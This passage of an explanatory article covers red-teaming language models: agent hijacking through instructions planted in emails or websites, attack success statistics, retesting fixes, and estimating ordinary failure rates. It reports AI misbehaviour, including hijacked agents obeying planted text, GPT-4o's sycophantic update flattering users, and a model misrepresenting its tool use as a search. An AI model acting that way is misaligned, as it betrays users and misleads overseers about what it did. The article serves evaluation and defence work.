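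Neither comparison proves that capability makes no difference. The models come from companies that spend very different amounts on safeguards, which could hide an effect of capability. Timm and colleagues say that letting a model reason for longer before it answers generally makes it harder to jailbreak. Even so, a team can't skip the test by assuming that a more capable model is safer.

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the testers' skill and the attacks they already know. If a team breaks this year's model in half the time it needed last year, the safeguards may be weaker or the team may have improved. Testing last year's model again with the team's current methods would help distinguish these explanations.

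### Attacks hidden in an agent's data

In the searches described so far, the attacker sends the prompt. An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, can also fail when its user is honest. In agent hijacking, an attacker puts instructions into an email, file or website that the agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's. The search then varies the planted text.

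CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, shows how much test results depend on using new attacks. The center tested agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces and services in which an agent working on a legitimate task encounters an instruction planted by an attacker. This version of the model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. Red-teamers from CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks using a random subset of the tasks in one environment and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest older one. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

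The held-back tasks make the 81% credible. A search that tries hundreds of attacks on the same few tasks will tend to pick some that succeeded by luck and would do worse on new tasks.

CAISI also found that repeated attempts made attacks more likely to succeed. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% when the testers made 25 attempts at each. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed. The average stayed at 80% because the tasks differed greatly, and attacks on some still failed most of the time. The tasks also differed in potential harm, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, so CAISI recommends looking at results for each task as well as the average.

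About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported on a public contest run by Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model, though success rates varied sharply. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way around. A team testing several models can therefore search for attacks on the most robust one first, then try the successful ones on the others. Automated auditors now extend this kind of search to whole simulated tasks.

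### Reporting a failure and testing the fix

A developer can fix a failure more easily if its engineers can reproduce it. The report should give them:

- the exact model version, the date and the means of access (developers can change a hosted system without changing its name);
- the full conversation, including standing instructions and anything the model's tools returned;
- the temperature and other settings;
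- the number of tries and the number of failures;
- the judge's verdict and a person's;
- the method and budget of the search that found it.

Engineers often misread a failure report that leaves out the number of tries. If a prompt causes a failure 2% of the time, an engineer who tries it ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no failures and may dismiss the report. The same problem arises when checking a fix. Ten clean answers would be likely even if nothing had changed, and it takes about 150 in a row to rule out the old 2% rate with 95% confidence.

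The team should also find out which part of the attack makes the model fail. It can remove one element at a time and measure the failure rate again. Timm and colleagues did something similar across their whole random sample, comparing the success rates of attacks with and without a given component. Some components added nothing or made attacks less effective. A developer who knows which component matters can work on the weakness it exploits instead of on one long prompt.

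Publishing such details would help attackers, so testers usually give them to the developer first. Timm and colleagues sent the companies an unredacted report before publication and left operational details out of the public version. Governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request the unredacted report. AISI has also worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to examine how well disclosure practices from computer security suit AI safeguards.

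Blocking the reported prompt is the quickest fix, but it achieves little. Developers already patch widely shared prompts, so Timm and colleagues adapted the ideas behind public attacks instead of copying the wording. They mainly recommend several independent layers of defense, such as filters on prompts and answers plus monitors on the model's reasoning or internal signals, so that one layer can catch what another misses.

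Retesting then has to establish how far the fix reaches:

| Retest | What a good result shows |
|---|---|
| The original prompt, many times | The fix blocks the reported case |
| The same technique with harmful requests that the developer has not seen | The fix does not depend on the topic |
| Reworded, translated and recombined versions of the technique | The fix does not depend on the wording |
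| A new search of the repaired system, with at least the original budget | Finding another way in has become harder |
| Harmless requests that resemble the attack | The fix does not get in the way of ordinary users |

The testers should withhold the requests and variants for the second and third retests until the fix is ready, or the developer may tailor the fix to them. The new search matters most where attackers are likely to adapt, as CAISI's hijacking tests showed.

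The retest should include harmless requests because a model can pass the other four by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that guards against this by combining the share of harmful requests a model refuses, including some that use adversarial attacks, with the share of similar but harmless requests it answers. Refusals carry more weight because the index covers only severe harms.

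A serious finding can take a model out of service until the fix is ready. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and within days the US government restricted it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that access returned on July 1, after the jailbreak had been dealt with. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later and found no universal jailbreak in the cyber domain. This is some evidence that the repaired safeguards also hold against other attacks, though it covers only static ones.

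The developer should keep the attack and its variants in its test set, because old failures can reappear in new models. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The developer should also retest each domain separately. The same expert-written attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but they produced as many or more on the newer model in the other four domains.

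## What an attack result says about ordinary use

A red team learns how a model responds to the prompts the team tried, but people deciding whether to rely on the model want to know how it will respond to their own. The model's worst-case behavior is some evidence of this, but weaker evidence than a high or low attack success rate might suggest.

### The worst case and the average

Let *p*(*x*) be the per-prompt failure probability of prompt *x*, and *w*(*x*) the share of ordinary prompts that are *x*. The shares add up to one, so the ordinary failure rate is a weighted average:

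Σ *w*(*x*) × *p*(*x*) ≤ the highest *p*(*x*) in the set.

The failure rate in ordinary use is an average over the prompts users send, so it can't exceed the failure rate on the worst of those prompts. Suppose someone proved that no prompt in a set makes the model fail more than once in a million answers. If the set contained everything ordinary users send, the ordinary failure rate would also be at most one in a million. This holds only if the proof covers the same system, settings and definition of failure as ordinary use.

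An attack can't prove a limit on how badly a model can behave, because there may be worse prompts than the one it found. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that the worst behavior found by any test that searches for prompts is only a lower bound on the worst behavior possible.

| Result | Failure probability of the worst prompt | Ordinary failure rate |
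|---|---|---|
| An attack succeeds 90% of the time | At least 90% | At least 90% of the share of ordinary prompts that match the attack, which is usually zero |
| Every attack tried fails | No upper limit | No upper limit |
| A proof that no prompt fails more than once in a million answers | At most 1 in 1,000,000 | At most 1 in 1,000,000 |

A model also doesn't need a low worst case to be safe in ordinary use. It can respond very harmfully to its worst prompt and still never fail ordinary users, if none of them sends that prompt.

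### Two models and a million prompts

Suppose two models each receive a million ordinary prompts. A red team has found a string of odd tokens that makes model A give a forbidden answer 90% of the time. No ordinary user ever types the string, and the model handles everything else correctly. Model B resists every attack the red team tries, but one ordinary prompt in 10,000 contains a phrasing that always makes it fail. The expected numbers of failures are

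model A: 1,000,000 × 0 × 0.9 = 0

model B: 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1 = 100.

Model A would look less safe than model B in an attack test, but only model B fails in ordinary use. This is consistent with the inequality, because model B fails on its worst prompt 100% of the time, while model A fails on its worst prompt only 90% of the time. The red team never found model B's worst prompt because they were looking for unusual inputs, and that prompt has ordinary phrasing.

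The ranking would be right if the question were about attackers. One determined person with a working attack may matter more than the average failure rate when the model's instructions could help someone build a weapon. But the ordinary failure rate matters more for wrong drug doses, since nearly everyone who asks about a dose wants the right answer.

### What a successful attack can reveal

One successful attack is enough to refute some claims. If a developer says it has removed a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, a single prompt that brings the knowledge back shows that it hasn't. Red teams also find problems that other tests overlook. Feffer and colleagues, who are critical of red teaming, concede that all six exercises they studied exposed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

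An attack may also exploit a weakness that affects ordinary users. Some attackers translate a harmful request into a language that the model learned from relatively little text, because its safety training may be weaker there. If it is, people who speak that language may encounter the same weakness with ordinary requests. But an unreadable string of tokens may exploit a quirk that no ordinary prompt triggers. Testers can check whether a weakness affects ordinary use by identifying which feature makes the attack work, writing ordinary prompts that share it, and measuring how often the model fails on them.

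Small changes in the wording of a request can make a model much more likely to fail. Angell and colleagues used a separate model to reword harmful requests without trying to make the target model fail. For one request, the worst of 25 rewordings raised the failure probability of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, from 0.02% to 45%. An attack that works by rewording may therefore exploit a sensitivity that users could trigger by accident. But the requests were harmful, so the experiment doesn't show how much wording matters for harmless ones.

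Finally, the inputs a model receives can change. Wu and Hilton (2024) warn in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that inputs which are very rare in training can become much more common in use, especially when someone chooses them deliberately. If model A's string spread online until it appeared in one prompt in 10,000, model A would fail about 90 times in a million prompts, nearly as often as model B. A developer who knows about the string can fix the weakness before it spreads.

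### The link between attacks and average error in image classifiers

The best evidence that attacks and average errors share a cause comes from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. A classifier that labels a picture correctly can often mislabel an almost identical copy if an attacker chooses the changes. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) asked whether these errors are surprising, given how often classifiers mislabel pictures with random noise added.

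For a linear classifier, the simplest kind, the error rate on noisy copies of a picture determines the distance from the original to the nearest error:

distance = −*σ* × Φ⁻¹(*μ*).

Here *σ* is the strength of the noise, *μ* is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With *σ* = 0.1 and *μ* = 1%, the distance is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23. A small color picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy lies 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5 from the original. A 1% error rate on noisy copies therefore implies that there is an error more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is.

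Ford and colleagues found that modern classifiers, though not linear, behaved much as the formula predicts. For most test pictures, the nearest error a search could find was about as far away as the error rate in noise implied. Training a classifier to resist attacks also reduced its errors in noise, and training it on noisy pictures made it somewhat harder to attack.

This supports a shared cause, but the mathematical guarantee only lets us infer nearby errors from the average error rate. By a theorem that holds for any classifier, if a share *μ* (below one half) of noisy copies are errors, at least half of the copies lie within −*σ* × Φ⁻¹(*μ*) of an error. Finding a nearby error does not imply a high error rate, because the error might be an isolated spot that random noise almost never hits.

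The theorem can also limit the average error rate, but only if the true distances to the nearest errors are known. With *σ* = 0.1, if more than half of the noisy copies were farther than 0.5 from any error, the error rate would have to be below one in a million. A search can't establish this, since it may have missed a closer error. Searches had already missed errors in several published defenses, which made errors harder for the usual searches to find but didn't remove them. Ford and colleagues tested those defenses on noisy pictures and found no improvement, so testing average performance would have exposed defenses that looked good because attacks on them had failed.

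The link also has exceptions. A classifier trained to resist attacks correctly identified only 55% of pictures with the most severe change in contrast, while an ordinary classifier identified 85%. It also did worse on pictures with simulated fog. Another classifier, trained on handwritten digits, became harder to attack without getting better at handling noise. "Average" here refers to pictures with added noise. Other researchers had reported that training against attacks reduces accuracy on clean pictures, which are closer to ordinary use.

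The result does not apply directly to language models. The theorem depends on pictures having a natural measure of distance and a simple kind of random noise. Prompts have no agreed equivalent of either, and the prompts people send are not random variations on one original. The study is still a good reason for testers to look for ordinary failures near a successful attack, but it does not provide a formula for how many they will find.

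### Changing the model for a cautious estimate

Searches over prompts can miss the worst case, so Che and colleagues propose attacking the model itself. They borrow the idea from engineering, where a building must withstand loads well beyond those expected in use. If a tester who can alter the model's weights recovers only a little dangerous knowledge, an attacker who can only write prompts will probably recover no more.

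They tested this on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, an open model, that had been trained to suppress knowledge of biology with dangerous uses. They used multiple-choice questions to measure how much of that knowledge each attack brought back. Five attacks changed the prompt, and six changed the model's weights or internal signals. Two of those six briefly retrained the model on biology papers, and the better of the two did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. UK AISI also contributed a private prompt attack, unknown to most of the team, and retraining did at least as well as that attack on 60 versions.

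These results make retraining a useful check on whether dangerous knowledge is still in a model. It is less useful for setting an upper limit on failures, because the pattern has exceptions, including five for AISI's attack, and all the models came from the same original. The limit is also very loose. In the version with the best overall score for suppressing the knowledge without harming other abilities, the model answered 26% of the questions correctly. The best prompt attack raised this to 28%, and the best attack on the model itself raised it to 66%, close to the original model's 70%. A limit that loose couldn't support a claim that users will see a failure less than once in a million prompts.

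A low score after retraining needs checking too. With one suppression method, eight of nine retraining attacks raised the score by no more than ten percentage points. But models trained with that method had trouble writing fluently, so they lost much of their usefulness.

The method also suits some failures better than others. Retraining can show whether a model still holds knowledge its developer tried to suppress, but it doesn't measure how often the model makes up a citation or misplaces a decimal point in ordinary use.

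### Why a failed attack proves little

Research on image classifiers suggests that a model that withstands a long list of attacks may still fail against the next one. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to resist one type of attack, then tested them against five types, in 32 variants. Classifiers trained to resist attacks that warp the picture remained weaker against the other types. Training on stronger warping generally improved their resistance to strong warping but made them more vulnerable to everything else. Resistance carried over better from some other types of training, so a tester can't assume that it will or won't transfer.

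Language models can show the same pattern. In CAISI's agent-hijacking tests, the agents resisted known attacks well, but the strongest new attack usually succeeded.

Che and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary. When they compared how well 11 attacks worked on the 65 versions of Llama, three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation. Many attacks therefore seem to exploit related weaknesses, and a few varied attacks may reveal most of what a much longer list would. But a model can do well on two factors and badly on the third, and models built from a single original probably have more in common than models from different developers. These results are a reason to choose attacks of different types, but a failed attack still doesn't set an upper limit on a model's harmful behavior.

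Wu and Hilton used language models small enough to run on more than four billion random inputs, so they knew the true probability of each rare output they studied. They chose outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some of their estimation methods search for inputs that trigger the output, and will probably give an estimate of zero if the search finds none. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this often happens with the rarest outputs. The true probability in these cases is low but not zero, and the failed search doesn't show how low it is.

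### Whether red teaming reassures more than it should

If neither a successful nor a failed attack measures ordinary risk, a developer can't answer every safety question by pointing to its red team. Feffer and colleagues argue that treating red teaming as a remedy for every possible risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They found that each exercise covered a limited set of problems, that public reports often left out what the testers had spent and what the developer had fixed, and that no exercise led to a decision to withhold the model. They warn that red teaming under those conditions could become a stamp of approval.

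The critics' evidence comes from public reports from 2024 and earlier, so it may miss work that companies kept private. Red-teaming findings can now have larger consequences, as when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5. But the criticism was mainly about what people infer from red teaming, and that problem remains.

Practitioners have responded partly by promising less. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft, acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current efforts work. It responds by describing how the company goes beyond running safety benchmarks on a model, testing whole products by imitating real attacks. This makes the results more relevant to real attackers, but still not to users who aren't attacking. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) accepts that red teaming is only a small part of the tools needed, and criticizes current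 practice for focusing on technical flaws in models.

AISI was also cautious about its own early tests, writing in May 2024 that its work gave no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe", and that users might interact with models in ways its testers had not anticipated. These replies largely concede the point about ordinary use and defend red teaming as a way to find and fix problems, a use the evidence supports.

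### Studies that measured failures with and without attacks

Experiments could partly answer whether attack results predict failures in ordinary use. A researcher could measure both on the same models and see whether models that resist attacks also fail less often when no one is attacking them. Few studies have come close to this, and those that have used harmful requests to test the models without attacks, which ordinary users seldom send.

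In an early example from May 2024, AISI put harmful questions to four models, first directly and then with a simple attack designed for each model. Without an attack, most models seldom complied, but one complied with up to 28% of a private set of questions. With an attack, every model complied at least once in five attempts on almost every question, so the attack results could not have shown which model complied most often without one. The models are long out of date, but the same problem arises whenever an attack succeeds on almost every question for every model.

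*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, both unchanged and rewritten with known attacks. The share of unsafe answers was 11.08% without attacks and 18.65% with them. Almost all of the increase came from the three smallest models, whose rates rose by about 21 percentage points on average.

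Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than they gave to the same requests without an attack. An attack success rate is therefore not a safe overestimate of the unattacked rate. It is an average over attacked prompts, not the worst case, so it can be lower than the rate on other prompts. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have been truly robust, may have failed to understand the rewritten requests, or may have refused because a prompt looked like a jailbreak. The automated judge, which tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, may also have contributed. They conclude that safety without attacks and resistance to attacks are "related but separate".

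FAR.AI's tests of commercial models also fit this description. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well without an attack, but the testers found universal jailbreaks only for Gemini. But the two measures were somewhat related, since Grok 4.5 did worst on both and Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the others on both. Four models are too few to estimate how closely the measures are linked.

Attacks usually make harmful answers more common. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) compared plain and attacked requests in ten languages and found that the attacks worked on most models in most languages. One exception was GPT-4o in Turkish, where the share of unsafe answers fell slightly under an attack.

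The measured difference depends heavily on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. Attacks that translated requests into less widely used languages appeared to succeed 96.0% of the time when the judge looked only for certain keywords, but 2.7% of the time when a language model graded the answers. In a separate experiment, the researchers sent each request unchanged 100 times. The language-model judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and the keyword judge found one for all of them. A study with a poor judge could therefore find a strong link between attacked and unattacked failures, or none, and neither result would be good evidence about the models.

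None of these studies measured how often the models fail on harmless prompts from real users. Testing whether attack results predict that rate would require a sample of such prompts large enough to contain failures, a judge accurate enough to recognize them, and enough models to tell a trend from a coincidence. Until someone runs that test, a team that wants to know how often its model fails in ordinary use has to sample ordinary prompts.

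## Testing on ordinary inputs and what zero failures proves

The direct way to measure the ordinary failure rate is to draw prompts at random from those that users send, run each through the complete system with its usual settings and filters, and have the judge mark the answers. The number of failures divided by the number of prompts estimates the rate. If every prompt has the same chance of selection, each trial fails with probability *p*, the ordinary failure rate, whether failures are spread across all prompts or concentrated in a few. It is hard to get a random sample of real prompts large enough to contain rare failures.

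### What a clean run proves

Suppose a team sends *n* prompts and sees no failures. If the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention rules out any failure rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, so the limit is the value of *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

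*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if *n* prompts produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*n*. If the judge catches only 90% of failures, the limit at 95% confidence rises to about 3.3/*n*.

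The 95% means that the test would wrongly pass a bad system at most 5% of the time. A developer who tests 20 versions whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit should therefore expect one to pass with no failures.

Published test sets are far too small to support claims about rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. Zero failures on it would put the failure rate below 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass the same test 59% of the time.

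A run with no failures can still be good evidence about common failures. Kaur's figures imply that a model that fails 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to get through 520 prompts without a failure as one that fails 1% of the time. But a model that fails 0.05% of the time is only 1.3 times as likely to do so as one that fails 0.1% of the time, so the same result hardly helps to tell those two apart.

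*Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses the rule to decide when to stop collecting an agent's conversations, and states two conditions. The team has to fix *n* in advance, because checking after every conversation makes the 95% only approximate, and it has to restart the count whenever the mix of tasks changes. The count should also restart after a change to the model, since a repair can introduce a new failure.

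### When a few prompts fail

If some prompts fail, the team can report a Clopper–Pearson interval, the exact method that *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes. For *k* observed failures, the 95% interval runs from the failure rate at which *k* or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time to the rate at which *k* or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

| Failures seen | 95% interval if the team sent 1,000,000 prompts (failures per million) | Prompts needed to support "below one in a million" |
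|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 0.2 to 7.2 | 6.3 million |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | 9.2 million |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 17.0 million |

The last column allows the full 5% for error at the upper end, as the rule of three does, because the claim is only about an upper limit. If a planned run of 3 million prompts produces even one failure, it no longer supports the claim. A team that expects an occasional failure should therefore plan a larger test from the start.

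Estimating a failure rate precisely takes more runs than setting an upper limit on it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million runs. Comparing two versions of a model also takes many runs. Kaur calculates that a team needs about 3,700 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting that the new version has halved a 1% failure rate.

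Testers also have to specify whether they counted prompts or answers. In the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported harmful output on 4 of 328 test prompts, which gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. It sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Kaur points out that users receive answers, so the rate that matters to them can't be calculated from the card.

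### Similar prompts and repeated answers

Trials that resemble one another carry less information than their number suggests. If prompts come in groups of *m* and results within a group have correlation *ρ*, a common approximation for the equivalent number of independent prompts is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*).

If 3,000 prompts come in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they are equivalent to about 880 independent prompts. A run with no failures would then support an upper limit of roughly 0.34% on the failure rate, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 were independent. Test sets built from templates have correlated prompts, as do samples that take many messages from each of a few users. Drawing single messages at random from a large body of traffic mostly avoids the problem.

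For the same reason, a team estimating an average rate learns more from a new prompt than from a second answer to an old one. Repeated answers help the team find out whether users can depend on the model for a particular question.

Suppose a model answers 98% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try. If it always fails on the same 2%, it will get the other 98% right ten times in a row. If it instead has a 2% chance of failing on every question, it will get only 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% right all ten times. One try per question can't distinguish these two cases.

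Some errors recur whenever a particular detail appears. Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in school math problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, came when one fraction was 2/7. Taking a majority vote over many answers removed random errors but not errors like this one. A test with a single fixed version of the problem would probably have missed it.

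### The limits of testing alone

Engineers working on aircraft and nuclear software had to do the same arithmetic decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

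The two NASA researchers also rejected two shortcuts. The first was to fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. For one program, the last bug that had to be fixed would have taken about 340,000 years to appear. The second was to run several separately written versions and use the majority output. The calculated reliability is very high if the versions fail independently, but in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. The same objection applies to multiplying the failure rates of a language model and its filters when nobody has tested them together.

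Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean run says about the future. For an observer with no other knowledge, the chance that a system that has worked for time *t₀* will last a further time *t* is

*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*).

The system therefore has a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. If we count prompts instead of hours, a test of one million prompts with no failures gives only a 10% chance that the next nine million will also produce none. Other evidence, such as the developer's record on earlier products, adds some confidence. But the two researchers concluded that even the combined evidence would fall short of the strictest requirements, often by several orders of magnitude.

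Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject 18 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They stood by their basic message but denied having set any fixed numerical limit. What a team can show depends on the system and the evidence available. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now about the test equipment and the program that checks the answers.

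Language models are now in much the same position. If running and judging a prompt costs one cent, 3 million prompts cost $30,000, so many developers could afford to test a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million. Testing a claim of one in a billion would cost $30 million. In both cases, the judge's errors are likely to be a bigger obstacle than the number of prompts.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use prior evidence cautiously. They start from a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 10 million, and assume the least favorable case consistent with it. If the trials are independent, about 830,000 prompts without a failure would then give 95% confidence that the rate is at most one in a million. Starting from 50% confidence would require about 3.3 million. The smaller number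 is justified only to the extent that evidence supports the initial 90% confidence.

The results change when the trials may be correlated. Salako and Zhao found cases in which a run with no failures gave less confidence than a run with some. If the initial confidence was too low, continued success eventually reduced it. A companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), reports that ignoring even slight correlation can, in the worst case, make reliability claims dangerously optimistic. Correlation is a greater concern for long conversations and agents, where one mistake can lead to the next, than for single messages drawn at random.

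Bishop questions whether such high reliability is necessary in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* The reliability a language model needs depends on what happens after a failure. A wrong drug dose is less dangerous if a pharmacist always checks it than if it goes straight to a parent, so a higher failure rate is tolerable when doses are checked. Another response is to extrapolate, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, but this requires an assumption about how the rarest failures are distributed.

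### Where ordinary prompts come from

A test with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for prompts like those tested. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries from a public log. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The two test sets may still represent attackers' prompts well.

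Each source of more realistic prompts has its own bias:

| Source | Main bias | Can an outside institute obtain it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's logs | Some users and products are missing, and the prompts reflect use of the current model | Usually not, because the conversations are private |
| Replay of those logs on a new model | The same, plus differences between the replay and the real product | Only if the developer runs it and shares the results |
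| Public chat logs | Old conversations from volunteers, with little use of tools | Yes |
| Simulated users | The habits of the model that writes the prompts | Yes |
| Staged release | Early users and the first few days may be untypical | Only if the developer shares the results |
| Monitoring after release | Failures that nobody measures or reports are missing | Mostly through public reports |

If a product has no logs yet, a team can simulate users by having a second language model play the customer and write as many prompts as the team wants. But the model may write clearer questions than people do, without the typos, missing details and odd requests that cause trouble. A team with some real prompts can check for this by asking another model to tell them from the simulated ones. If it can't, that would show that typical simulated prompts look realistic, but not that unusual ones appear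 as often as they do in real use.

### Replaying past traffic on a new model

The most thorough test of replay comes from OpenAI, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026). The team takes a random sample of past conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next answer. An automated judge then counts the failures in each category, such as lying about tool use. After release, the same judge examines real traffic so the team can check its forecast.

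The sample contained about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded business customers, API traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The rates therefore describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

The study comes close to the comparison that earlier research on attacks lacked. OpenAI's usual safety tests include "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For 13 cases in which the rate of a failure changed by at least half between models, Williams and colleagues checked whether each method had predicted the direction of the change. Replay was right in 12 cases and the challenging prompts in seven, about as many as guessing would get right. The challenging prompts are not attacks written to break a model, but the result is direct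 evidence that a test made of hard cases can be a poor guide to ordinary use.

Predicting the size of the rate was harder. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, off by a factor of 21, was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. Replay also failed one of the preregistered tests because overall it did no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It was more useful when rates changed substantially.

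Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the real product, such as how tools behaved. Changes in what users asked mattered less. Williams and colleagues estimate that, with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about a factor of 2.5. They consider much of the mismatch an engineering problem that OpenAI can fix. An advantage of replay is that models seldom recognize it as a test.

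Two weaknesses would remain even with a perfect copy. The forecast and the later check used the same judge, so their agreement shows that replay can predict what the judge will flag, including its mistakes. Replay is also subject to the rule of three. OpenAI does not expect it to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages and recommends red teaming for those.

Outside institutes can try the same method on WildChat, a public set of a million conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations on five OpenAI models. 95% of their forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to support a precise limit.

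The public forecasts were worst for failures involving agents, with errors about 37 times as large as for other categories. About two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. An institute that wants better evidence could ask the developer to replay private traffic, record the forecast before release and publish the comparison afterwards.

### Staged release and the GPT-4o update

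In a staged release, the developer first gives the new model to a small share of users. If a product receives a billion prompts a day, 1% of its traffic provides a sample of 10 million prompts a day, more than three times the number needed to support a claim of one failure in a million. But real users are exposed to the failures, about ten a day at a rate of one in a million, and someone still has to detect them. Monitoring also has to continue after the full release. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehavior often varied more during the life of one model than between successive models, though changes to the product's instructions may explain part of this.

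OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows that a staged release can miss a common failure. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

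The standard tests before release generally looked good. A small group of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the model because the users responded well.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

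The A/B test used real people and ordinary prompts, but OpenAI was measuring whether users liked the answers, and people can like being flattered. A larger test with the same measure would probably have given the same reassuring result. A judge looking for sycophancy might have found it in a few thousand ordinary conversations. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to letting concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

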